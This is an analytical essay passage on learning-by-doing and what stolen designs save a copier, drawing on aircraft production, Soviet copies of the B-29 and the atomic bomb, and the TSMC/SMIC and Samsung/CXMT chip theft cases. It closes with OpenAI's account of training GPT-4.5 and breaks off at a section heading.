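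The objection about missing parts is more serious. Kleiner and colleagues built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline that urgently needs a part may insist that the manufacturer take it from an unfinished aeroplane. Without including organizational forgetting, the model closely matched actual costs, even during a period when costs rose as McDonnell Douglas increased output to meet new orders.

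Lockheed's labour per aircraft also rose while output was recovering, when suppliers would be most likely to fall behind. Workers who lack parts have to leave gaps in the aircraft and fill them later, and the extra hours would look like lost skill in Benkard's data. The effect can be large. At an aircraft plant described in *The Cost of Upstream Strikes*, assembly costs rose by 47% during a strike elsewhere in its supply chain and stayed high for months afterwards.

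Forgetting also played a smaller role when the three economists applied their model to the L-1011. This result is weaker than the one for the MD-80 because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a stand-in. They did not conclude that forgetting was absent, but Benkard's 4% a month is better read as an upper estimate than as a central one.

### Several versions on one line

For a time, McDonnell Douglas built the MD-80 on the same line as the older DC-9, which had the same fuselage cross-section but a different wing and different electronics. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) reports that Kleiner and his co-authors found this mixing dramatically increased the cost of the DC-9. Their work weakens the case for forgetting but supports Benkard's other finding, that experience with one aircraft is only partly useful for another.

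Bongers looked for the same effect in the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin builds three versions of it on one assembly line in Fort Worth, Texas. The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35B can land vertically, and the F-35C has larger wings for use on aircraft carriers. All three were based on a single airframe to save development costs. Bongers estimated that the F-35A's cost fell by about 9% with each doubling of cumulative output, compared with about 14% for two earlier fighters, the F-22A and the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet. At those rates, after seven doublings, or 128 aircraft, the cost would be 52% of its starting level for the F-35A and 35% for the earlier fighters.

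The difference may not come from the shared line. Bongers had only nine years of data on the F-35A, covering 135 aircraft. Once the formula also included a time trend or the production rate, the learning effect was no longer statistically significant. The F-35 also differed from the other two fighters in many ways besides the number of versions. The comparison fits Benkard's finding but would not establish it alone.

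Bongers also had to use the price the US government paid for each aircraft, adjusted for inflation, instead of hours of labour. Many things besides labour can affect that price. The price of an F-35A later rose from $77.9 million in the fourteenth production lot, according to Air Data News, to $92 million in the eighteenth and nineteenth, according to Aero Corner (2026). The programme office told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the total price agreed for those two lots had risen by less than the relevant measures of inflation. Workers may well have kept getting faster while the price went up.

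Bongers's estimates of forgetting are even less reliable. They imply that the Super Hornet programme kept only 7% of its experience from one year to the next, and Bongers concludes that the other two programmes kept none. But the margin of error for the F-22A is so wide that the estimates are equally consistent with that programme keeping all of its experience.

### What a new generation does to a lead

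Experience can carry over between products much better than it did at Lockheed. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) followed a factory that made five generations of a high-technology hardware component over ten years. Knowledge moved quickly from older generations to newer ones, and the factory was more productive when it made several generations at once. The study found no sign of forgetting. But little or nothing carried over to products outside the main family, and productivity fell when customers ordered many special variations. The amount of experience that carries over to a new product evidently depends on how many of the tasks stay the same.

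A new product generation can shrink a leader's advantage even if the leader's staff stays the same. Suppose a leader has built one product at a steady rate for many years and then switches entirely to a new one. In the same month, a newcomer with no experience starts building the new product at the same rate. The table uses Benkard's estimates of learning and forgetting and varies only how much experience carries over to the new product.

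| Experience that carries over | Leader's extra labour per unit at the switch | Newcomer's extra labour after one year, compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 82% |
| 70% | 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 30% | 114% | 28% |

If 70% of experience carries over to the new model, as at Lockheed, the leader loses some of its progress along the learning curve but stays well ahead. A newcomer gets close within a year only if carry-over is far lower and the newcomer matches the leader's output from the first month. A newcomer that spends that year learning to make the old product would gain much less, since only part of its own experience would carry over when it switched. A company with a stolen recipe has the same problem if the recipe describes a generation that its owner is about to replace, as can happen when AI developers move to new chips.

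## Soviet copies of the B-29 bomber and the plutonium bomb

Lockheed had its own engineers and records to draw on when it moved from one model to the next. The Soviet Union had no such engineers or records when it set out in 1945 to copy two American products, the B-29 Superfortress bomber and the plutonium bomb. But it had an unusually complete design for each, and historians can date both the order to copy and the first working copy.

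### The Tu-4

In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was still neutral towards Japan and kept the aircraft. On 22 June 1945 it formally began a project to copy them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. Stalin wanted an exact copy within two years and gave the job to Andrei Tupolev, who had to stop work on his own long-range bomber. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept another for reference and flew the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings.

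The main factory, at Kazan, received its drawings in April 1946 and completed its first aircraft on 28 February 1947, according to Nuclear Companion's *Tupolev Tu-4 Production*. The aircraft, later named the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May, almost 23 months after the order. Flight tests continued through 1949, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tu-4 BULL* dates the start of deployment to that year. Few aircraft were available earlier, because the factories built only 17 in 1948, followed by 161 in 1949 and 312 in 1950, according to figures from a Russian state archive. Other sources give lower totals for the whole programme. On any of these dates, the first flight came only about halfway between the order and useful service.

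A finished aircraft shows what its parts look like but not how to make them. The B-29's aluminium skin was typically a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, which Soviet mills could not produce because they worked in metric sizes. Tupolev instead used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) explains that engineers therefore had to work out for each part whether a thinner sheet would be strong enough or a thicker one too heavy. They kept the total weight within 1% of the target. They also had to find out what unfamiliar plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were made of, and find someone to make them.

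More than 900 factories and institutes took part in copying the B-29, and many had to make things that were new to Soviet industry. The hardest was probably the fire-control system, which used analogue computers to aim guns by remote control, and Western observers were surprised that the copy worked. Soviet industry could not make the tyres, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus.

Tupolev used a Soviet engine, the ASh-73TK, instead of copying the B-29's. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and the ASh-73TK was descended from them. To this engine they added the B-29's turbocompressor and heat-resistant bearings. The Soviet Union also had other experience in building aircraft. By 1940 it had the world's largest force of four-engined bombers, and during the war its factories built tens of thousands of simpler aircraft. According to Smithsonian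 magazine, however, they had always struggled to maintain quality when mass-producing complicated ones.

The early Tu-4s had overheating engines, runaway propellers and unreliable landing gear. The first B-29s had also overheated, so the Soviet engineers had to solve a problem that the Americans had already faced. Examining a B-29 gave them only limited help with the engine, because the Tu-4 used a different one. They also couldn't learn from it what the Americans had discovered since 1944.

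Missing parts may have caused some of the slow start in production. Such shortages can look like inexperience, as in the dispute over Lockheed's costs. The CIA's *Production of TU-4 Aircraft at Aircraft Plant No. 22 in Kazan* (1952) reports that in 1949 an informant saw workers at Kazan fitting engines, guns and landing gear in the open air. The agency's analysts suspected either a shortage of parts or trouble keeping to the production schedule. About 70 Tu-4s stood on the factory's airfield, which the analysts took for roughly a month's output. But Kazan built only 120 aircraft in the whole year, according to the archive figures, so 70 was about seven months' output. Those aircraft may have been waiting for parts, repairs or crews.

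### What the atomic spies supplied

The Soviet Union could fly a B-29 before copying it, but it had only documents for the plutonium bomb, and those who read them had to decide whether to believe them.

The first important report was British. It reached Moscow in October 1941 and concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway describes what followed in an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). Nobody acted on the report at first, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet project, read it about a year later and judged that very good physicists had written it.

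The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to study, and Fuchs told them that its atoms split spontaneously. This spontaneous splitting rules out the simplest bomb design, in which a gun fires one piece of plutonium into another, because the chain reaction starts too early and blows the pieces apart. The Americans instead surrounded a plutonium core with explosives that squeezed it, a method called implosion, and Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description of their bomb. He was one of at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Historians identified the fourth, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

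Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, chose to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They knew enough to judge what they read about it. Before the German invasion, Khariton and a colleague had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium.

### From documents to plutonium

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. The project's leaders did not yet know where they would get the uranium. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. These deposits and mines elsewhere in Eastern Europe supplied most of the uranium the project used in its early years. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people. About half of them mined or looked for uranium, and another 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked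 at the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium.

Operators make plutonium by leaving uranium in a reactor until some of it turns into plutonium, then separating the two chemically. The Soviet reactor design required very pure uranium metal and very pure graphite, and the Soviets had to learn to make both in bulk. Their first experimental reactor started in December 1946. The first production reactor followed in mid-1948, and workers separated the first plutonium metal in mid-1949, according to doc.surf's *Soviet atomic bomb project*. The Soviets tested the bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin's order and 49 months after the first American test.

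Kurchatov originally promised a bomb in 1947. Holloway says that trouble with the first reactor forced the project to close it for a year, but the halt was probably shorter, because the reactor started in mid-1948 and the project produced its first plutonium metal in mid-1949. Uranium enrichment went worse and yielded no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Once they had a working reactor, the Soviets were no faster than the Americans at building a bomb. The Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first bomb test, and the Soviets took 32. The bombers followed a similar pattern. The B-29 went into combat 21 months after its first flight in September 1942, and the Tu-4 took about two years from first flight to deployment. The comparison is unfair to the Soviet engineers, whose country had just lost some 26 million people and much of its industry.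 They might have been even slower without the American designs, but they still had to do the work of getting a plant to run.

### How much time espionage saved

Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that without espionage the Soviet Union would have needed another two or three years. FAS cites estimates of about two years. Michael Gordin, another historian of the Soviet project, leaves open whether the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists worked so hard to check and adapt what they received. Gordin does grant that the spies removed a great deal of uncertainty, and scientists who know that one route works don't risk losing years on another that fails.

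The disagreement is about how fast the same physicists would have worked without the spies, which nobody can observe. American forecasts are an imperfect substitute. In 1946 one group put the first Soviet bomb five years away, and in 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton expected it no earlier than 1952, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949, two or three years earlier than these forecasts, which happens to match Holloway's estimate. But espionage can't explain the whole gap, because CIA analysts also failed to allow for other kinds of help. *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* lists several, including published information, captured German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work.

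The date of the first plutonium also limits how much time a stolen bomb design could have saved, because no plutonium bomb, copied or original, could have been ready before mid-1949. Fuchs's description saved two years if Soviet designers working alone would have needed until 1951, but almost nothing if they would have had their own bomb ready by mid-1949. Information about making plutonium could have saved time in either case, because plutonium production was the bottleneck. Two years seems more plausible to me than none, since checking a result is usually easier than finding it, but neither figure comes from a testable calculation.

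### Materials, experience and checking

The four years included three kinds of delay, each with a different remedy. A project that lacks materials and plant needs mines, factories and money. If its staff lack operating experience, they have to run the plant and learn from its faults, or the project has to hire people who have done so. If its scientists doubt the stolen information, they have to test it or find a second source.

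The evidence is clearest for the effect of missing materials, which skill could not replace. In 1945 Khariton helped find a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year in building the experimental reactor.

The reactor's closure is the delay most likely to have come from inexperience. People who had run such a reactor before might have avoided the fault or repaired it sooner, though poor materials could also have caused it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives more weight to experience and argues that the Soviets had to reinvent practical skills that the plans did not contain. Some of Britain's scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. Their experience evidently could not make up for Britain's smaller effort and the fact that it, too,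 had to build a plutonium industry.

Dennis's example of the Livermore laboratory comes closer to isolating the effect of experience. The United States founded Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, with access to everything Los Alamos had written down and to an existing nuclear industry. Its first two tests failed, but its designers were deliberately trying new designs and materials, so the failures are weaker evidence of how a faithful copy would have fared. Pakistan reportedly received both a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, and Dennis judges that this barely sped up its programme. A shortage of material would not explain that result, at least for a first bomb, though the evidence comes from news reports.

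Soviet scientists spent a lot of effort on checking, partly because of secrecy. Kurchatov could not tell most colleagues about the spies, so he suggested promising lines of research and let them do the work themselves, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Many believed that another Soviet group had already solved the same problem. But by repeating American measurements, physicists also learned how to make them, which they would have needed to do eventually. Some of the time spent on checking therefore also built experience, and no record could show how much.

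The delays also overlapped. Suppose a plutonium plant takes 46 months to deliver, while designers spend 20 months checking a stolen design and another 20 building everything except the core. Skipping the checks would not make the bomb ready sooner, because the finished parts would just wait longer for plutonium. The Soviet project was probably in this position by the end, since it tested its bomb within a few months of obtaining plutonium metal. Checks on the bomb design can have delayed the test by those few months at most. Checks on the reactor and the separation process could have delayed it longer, because the bomb could not be finished without plutonium.

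The Tu-4 needed no comparable checking because the B-29 was already flying. Its four years from order to service therefore came almost entirely from the other two causes. The half-finished aircraft at Kazan show how hard those causes are to separate, since the records list dates and output but not the hours lost to each fault or missing part.

A company that steals a training recipe and already owns a large cluster would not face the shortage that dominated the Soviet bomb project, so four years is a poor forecast of its delay. It could also check much of the recipe with little compute by training small models. But small models would not reveal the faults that appear only when tens of thousands of chips run together. The company would have to learn about those on the full-sized cluster, as the Soviet operators did on their full-sized reactor.

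## Chipmaking: learning rates and stolen process recipes

The Soviet Union had to create industries to supply the materials before it could use the designs it had stolen. A company that copies a memory chip can buy most of its machines from the original maker's suppliers, so the time it takes should be better evidence of how much missing experience slows a copier. Researchers have also long measured learning in chipmaking, and courts have examined two of the industry's best-known thefts.

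### Why a complete recipe starts with low yields

A chip factory makes hundreds of identical chips at once on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer. The yield is the share of those chips that work. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether its chips work or not, so

cost per working chip = cost of processing a wafer ÷ (chips on the wafer × yield)

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, but that experience can bring the share below 10%. A rise in yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth. At a progress ratio of 80%, that reduction would take about ten doublings of cumulative output, or a thousandfold increase. After that, higher yield can cut the cost by at most another 10%, since yield can't exceed 100%.

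The number of steps in chipmaking helps explain low yields. Suppose a process has 600 steps, each of which ruins a few chips at random. If 99.6% of chips survive each step, only 9% survive all 600, compared with 89% if the survival rate per step is 99.98%. Real faults are not this regular, but the example shows how a factory can carry out every step in the right order, almost perfectly, and still throw away most of its chips.

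The written process gives settings such as temperatures and times, but two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently, and a setting that suits one may leave a layer too thick on the other. Engineers have to test the faulty chips to find the step that spoiled them. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to this deliberate work and argues that learning does not happen automatically as output grows. It also argues that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only at the original site, so a company loses part of this knowledge when it moves the process to another factory. A thief should expect to lose at least as much, because he has less access to the original site than its owner does.

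IBM limited this loss. In the early 1980s it made the same memory chip in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont. Its engineers, whom Irwin and Klenow quote, measured each cause of lost yield at both plants and regularly compared the results. Yields rose at both plants. A company with a stolen process can measure its own yield losses, but it usually has no current figures from the owner's factory to compare them with.

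### How fast memory makers learned

Irwin and Klenow studied quarterly shipments of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory in computers, from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of chips, from 4K (about 4,000 bits) to 16M (about 16 million bits). On average, cost fell by 20% each time a firm's experience doubled, the same rate that aircraft engineers had adopted as a standard decades earlier.

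They had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from the market price and each firm's market share. In their model, larger firms have lower costs:

cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The 1.8 measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. A firm with 18% of the market would have costs equal to 90% of the price, and one with 1.8% would have costs of 99%. The formula subtracts from a firm's cost the future savings it expects from the experience it gains, since a firm may sell its first chips at a loss to learn.

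A firm can gain market share for reasons other than efficiency, which weakens the method. If a government paid a chipmaker to build extra factories and sell at a loss, the formula would underestimate the firm's costs. Prices also fall when competition reduces profits. Irwin and Klenow use market shares to account for this, but their adjustment works only if firms compete as they assume.

The table shows their estimates for each generation, except for a second version of the 16K chip. The third column allows for a steady change in cost over time unrelated to experience. The last column gives the value of making one chip of the previous generation relative to making one of the current generation.

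| Generation | Cost reduction when experience doubles | With a time trend | Value of a previous-generation chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 22% | 22% | not estimated |
| 16K | 29% | 20% | 36% |
| 64K | 23% | 22% | 31% (not significant) |
| 256K | 20% | 21% | none |
| 1M | 18% | 1% | 13% |
| 4M | 19% | 32% | none |
| 16M | 16% | 7% | none |

Including the time trend lowers the average rate only from 20% to 18%, but it changes the rates for the last three generations a great deal. The average is therefore much more reliable than the estimate for any one chip. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM firms, found less learning after accounting for firms making several products at once. It also found that learning was strongest early in a chip's life.

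The memory chips that Irwin and Klenow studied are now very old, and the slides *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors* describe their work as the last rigorous evidence on the subject. Newer work suggests that learning is not limited to early memory chips. In *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues used the prices that contract chipmakers charge their customers and found learning across production technologies.

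### Learning from other firms' chips

Irwin and Klenow also estimated how much a firm learned from chips that others made. They defined a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's. The fraction averaged about 0.3, so a firm learned over three times as much from one of its own chips as from one of a competitor's. Whether the competitor was in the same country made no measurable difference.

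The rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so firms still gained more experience in total from others than from their own production. The same may have been true of the wartime shipyards.

Taken literally, the formula implies that a newcomer's costs start out close to the leader's. Suppose the leader has made 100 million chips and other firms have made 400 million. The leader's experience is 100 plus 0.3 × 400, or 220 million. A newcomer that has made no chips has experience of 0.3 × 500, or 150 million, and at a progress ratio of 80% its costs are only about 13% higher than the leader's.

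That is hard to reconcile with factories discarding most of their first chips. The discrepancy may be partly because Irwin and Klenow used shipment data, which include a firm only once it has chips to sell. Its spending on building a factory, testing the process and raising the yield to a saleable level came earlier. A company copying a process could spend years at that stage without appearing in such a study.

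Irwin and Klenow also could not say how the knowledge travelled. Engineers might have changed jobs, firms might have worked together, or staff at rival companies might have traded information. Irwin and Klenow tested whether partners in joint ventures learned more from each other, but the results were too imprecise to tell. Some of these routes cost money, and some are open only to firms that others want to deal with.

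### A new start with each generation

Irwin and Klenow found clear evidence that experience with one generation of chips helped with the next in only two of the seven cases they tested. A firm learned about 36% as much about making 16K chips from producing a 4K chip as from producing a 16K chip. For 256K and 1M chips, the figure was about 13%. In one other case the estimate was 31%, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so a useful amount of carry-over there can't be ruled out. Even 13% can help at first, because a firm may have made many of the old chips by the time a new generation arrives.

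This is still far less than the 70% that Benkard estimated for Lockheed's two airliner models. It also fits the turnover among DRAM makers. Seven firms entered the market between the 16K and 64K generations, and five left. Another four entered and three left before the 256K chip. Entry would have been harder if older firms had carried all their experience into each new generation, though a growing market could have attracted some of the newcomers anyway.

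A stolen process can help a company enter the market, but product cycles last only three to five years, so what the company learns from it may soon be of little use.

### TSMC and SMIC

In December 2003 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that pioneered making chips to other firms' designs, sued SMIC, a Shanghai competitor founded three years earlier. TSMC alleged that SMIC had hired more than a hundred of its employees and asked some of them to bring documents about its manufacturing processes. SMIC settled in 2005, agreeing to pay $175 million. TSMC sued again the following year, claiming that SMIC had broken the agreement and was using TSMC's secrets in newer products. In November 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misappropriated trade secrets and breached the settlement. Within days SMIC settled again, agreeing to give TSMC $200 million and a stake in SMIC.

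The verdict established the theft, which had previously been only an allegation. Neither the verdict nor the amount SMIC paid shows how much time the documents saved. SMIC had also hired the people who knew how to use TSMC's documents, and it bought machines from the same international suppliers. By 2009 it also had several years of its own production experience and a licence for one of IBM's processes.

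SMIC still lagged behind TSMC. TSMC began volume production of 28-nanometre chips in 2011, and SMIC did so in 2015. (Nanometre figures are names for generations of the technology, and smaller ones are newer.) TSMC started producing the next major generation in 2015, and SMIC in 2019. The disputed documents described processes several generations older than these, so they could hardly have helped SMIC with the details. They may have helped SMIC enter the business, but it had not caught up with TSMC ten years later.

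### Samsung's process and CXMT

The dates are better documented in the more recent case, which involves ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in Hefei in 2016 that is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM. South Korean prosecutors accuse former Samsung employees of giving CXMT Samsung's process for 18-nanometre DRAM, part of what the industry calls the 10-nanometre class. According to Shaik (2025), Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing the process and began mass production in February 2016.

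Samsung's Process Recipe Plan covers about 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment and settings they require, according to iNews24's *Samsung's 1.6 Trillion Won Technology Goes to China* (2026). Wikitree's *"100% Samsung's"* (2026), relaying reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, states that investigators concluded that an engineer named Park, who had worked on the process at Samsung, copied details by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016. If the notes covered every step, each page had to hold about fifty, with little more than a line for each. The notes also included ways of improving yield, according to Yang's report for Reuters in December 2025, when prosecutors indicted ten people.

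Courts have ruled on only part of this account. In April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Jeon, who had worked at Samsung for 28 years, to seven years in prison. It found that Jeon had conspired with others and used technology he knew to be Samsung's. ZDNet Korea's *Former Samsung Man Accused of CXMT Leak Gets Five Years on Appeal* (2026) reports that the Seoul High Court cut the sentence to five years in October, partly because Jeon had gathered information on equipment purchases rather than working directly on developing the process. An appeal court had also sentenced Kim, CXMT's first head of development, to six years. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent that case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets. Park, who is accused of copying the plan, is in China and wanted by Interpol, and so has not been tried.

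Most of the other defendants deny knowing that the plan was stolen. They argue that former Samsung engineers developed CXMT's process by pooling what they remembered. If that is true, CXMT's progress came from the people it hired, and the documents added little.

Prosecutors reply that CXMT did try to work from memory and that the result was poor. They told the High Court that CXMT's own plan had 536 steps and grew to 615 after another engineer joined. ZDNet Korea describes this engineer as a specialist in one type of machine, while Wikitree credits the change to Park, whose field it gives as process design. The two reports appear to concern the same person. The increase proves little, because a new colleague with a better memory could also have added 79 steps.

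Physical evidence is more persuasive. Investigators searching a server found a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's plan. Prosecutors also say that CXMT's documents kept Samsung's internal labels and notes, according to iXBT's *Detailed Plan for Stealing Samsung Technology* (2026). Engineers working from memory would have no reason to reproduce those labels and notes, even if together they could recall the order of several hundred steps.

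Jeon's testimony has attracted the most attention but deserves less weight. He said he was completely certain the plan was Samsung's because in 2018 CXMT ordered equipment worth 1.5 trillion won all at once, which he thought no company would do without a proven process. But he also told the High Court that he had worked only on processes down to 40 nanometres and knew nothing about the 18-nanometre one. At his first trial he said engineers could rebuild the plan from memory, but on appeal he called this impossible. By then he had reason to please the prosecution, and the court counted his cooperation as a witness in other cases in his favour.

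### Seven years from notebook to mass production

CXMT began mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, about seven years after Park allegedly copied the plan and seven years after Samsung did. On the prosecutors' account, CXMT took longer to produce the chip with a recipe than Samsung had taken to develop it. But Samsung started with working factories and long experience of making memory, whereas CXMT was only a few months old.

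CXMT had hoped to be much quicker. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* (2026) describes an August 2016 plan, known as Project Hefei, that prosecutors attribute to the company. Under the plan, CXMT would obtain Samsung's recipe by September, hire key engineers by October, finish research and development in July 2017, and be processing 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. Prosecutors say the company's head of development, who had led DRAM development at Samsung, was behind the plan. If they are right, even someone with that background expected the recipe and a group of experienced engineers to produce results in two years, though anyone writing an investment plan has a motive to be optimistic.

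The time CXMT took to reach mass production after 2018 is the closest available measure of the know-how missing from the recipe. Once Park had joined, the order of steps in CXMT's process hardly changed, according to Wikitree, and by 2018 the company was confident enough to order a full production line. Mass production began about five years later. Prosecutors say that CXMT had to adjust the data to its own equipment and validate the results, but public sources don't show how much of the five years went to that work and how much to putting up buildings and installing machines. CXMT may also have given priority to other products, since iXBT reports that it was making DDR4, a common type of memory, within a few years of its founding. Five years is therefore an upper limit for the delay caused by inexperience after the order, and the true figure could be much lower.

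### People, suppliers and the documents

According to Financial News' *[Editorial] 'Economic Spies' Undermining the Future* (2025), CXMT offered the engineers two to four times their previous salaries, and offered some development managers up to 3 billion won (about $2 million). Some of those indicted worked at CXMT for four to six years. If the recipe had been enough, CXMT could have let them go much sooner. Chen and Hsiao report in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* that three former Samsung employees still held key research and development posts at CXMT when prosecutors indicted them in October 2025.

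Park's case makes it especially hard to separate the value of people from the value of documents. According to prosecutors, CXMT's process improved rapidly after Park arrived, but Park brought both the notes and the experience of working on the process at Samsung. Comparing CXMT before and after Park's arrival therefore can't show whether the notes were essential or Park hardly needed them.

Suppliers were another source of knowledge. Companies that sell chipmaking machines usually help install them and get them running, and they learn from every factory they serve. This help can be lawful, as it is when hardware vendors help AI developers, but the prosecutors say CXMT also illegally obtained technology belonging to SK Hynix, another Korean memory maker, through a supplier.

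The documents probably helped CXMT most clearly in choosing equipment. According to prosecutors, CXMT had a production plan with specific suppliers and machine models after it obtained the recipe. Without a recipe, a new company would normally have to develop a process on a small line before it could safely order machines for a whole factory. Jeon's reasoning about the 2018 order is weak evidence of where the plan came from, but it explains how a recipe could save time. A stolen training recipe could save time in the same way if it specified the chips, network and software for a cluster.

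How much time the documents saved depends on what CXMT's engineers could have done without them. If they had needed five years, as Samsung did, before the company was confident enough to order the equipment, the order would have come in 2021 instead of 2018, and mass production perhaps in 2026. If they could have rebuilt the process from memory in three years, the documents saved only one year. According to TechSpot, prosecutors believe CXMT avoided much of the usual trial and error, which would favour the five-year estimate. The defendants' account implies that the documents saved almost no time.

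### After the copied generation

CXMT has kept advancing since 2023. Its share of worldwide DRAM revenue reached 10% for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to iNews24. But revenue is a poor measure of skill when prices are changing quickly. ZDNet Korea reported a forecast that CXMT's third-quarter sales would be up about 600% on a year earlier, more than a company could plausibly achieve just by making more chips. Industry estimates of China's lag behind South Korea are a better guide. People in the industry now put the lag in DRAM and related products at around three years in some areas, compared with seven years for the 18-nanometre process. These are informal judgements about different products, but they suggest the lag is shrinking.

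Notes from 2016 can't explain that, because Samsung has introduced several newer processes since. By November 2026 CXMT had verified a prototype of a more compact memory cell, according to Newsway's *CXMT Verifies Next-Generation 4F² DRAM Prototype* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix are still developing the same technology.

Prosecutors nevertheless say the stolen process laid the groundwork for CXMT's later work on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use. That would require much of the experience to have carried over from one product to another. Irwin and Klenow's results suggest that little does, in which case CXMT owes most of its recent progress to its own production, its research and the people it kept hiring. Their data end in 1992, though, and a company that learned to run its first factory on a stolen process would have kept that skill when it moved on to other products.

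## OpenAI: the training of GPT-4.5 and the move of training work to agents

Outsiders know little about what CXMT's engineers did between ordering their machines and reaching mass production. OpenAI has been more open about its own difficulties. In 2025 it published "Pre-Training GPT-4.5", a recorded discussion in which three members of the team described how they trained the model. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, describing it in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) as its largest model yet. The three gave few figures and were speaking for their employer, so their account is better evidence of what kinds of trouble arose than of how severe it was.

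### Preparing for a larger scale

According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes with quotations from the discussion, the project began about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster was coming. The goal was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. By OpenAI's convention, a full step in the GPT number meant a hundredfold increase, so a half step meant a tenfold increase. This presumably referred to the amount of computation, since there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

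The team prepared for about a year before starting the run. It made several very large trial runs and checked that each planned improvement kept helping as the model grew, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Six to nine months before the launch, the model designers and the people building the computing system also began fitting their designs to each other. If the network was going to be slow, for instance, they could choose a model that put less load on it.

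The team still started the run with known problems unsolved. "We almost always go into a launch with a lot of unresolved issues," one member said. Waiting would have left an expensive cluster idle, and some faults appear only at full scale, so the team had to judge which problems could wait.

No single cluster had enough chips to train GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says the team had to train across several clusters at once (transcribed in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website). Links between clusters are usually slower than links inside one, which matters when copies of the model have to keep exchanging gradients. The team also had to change how its software managed the state of the run, which is the data that a checkpoint saves.

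Tootoonchian said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same stack (the combination of hardware and software) as GPT-4. A thief with the GPT-4 recipe would therefore have had to make the same changes as OpenAI to reach the next scale, without help from the people who wrote the recipe.

### Failures early in the run

Failures were frequent at first and then became much rarer. The speakers blamed the early failures on a new generation of hardware, whose problems engineers had yet to discover and understand. Learning may not explain the whole improvement, because the weak machines in any large new batch tend to fail first, and replacing them lowers the failure rate even if engineers learn nothing about the rest. Meta has published failure counts for its clusters, but OpenAI gave none for GPT-4.5, so nobody outside the company can separate the two effects or calculate a progress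 ratio.

Because failures were more common early on, a team that plans for the failure rate of a settled cluster will have too few spare machines in the first weeks and will lose more working time than it expected. A newcomer using a stolen recipe could make this mistake if the recipe dates from late in a run, when the settings suited a cluster that failed less often.

At one stage, the team's status tracker showed that the GPT-4.5 training run would take two years to finish. The estimate fell as engineers fixed faults and improved performance, and some changes to the method during the run helped more than they had expected. The training took hundreds of people and, in one speaker's words, almost all of OpenAI's effort. A rival that started with the same slow system and could not improve it would have finished so late that its model would probably have been obsolete. Its lack of operating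 experience would then have been a barrier, even though it could complete the run.

### One bug with several symptoms

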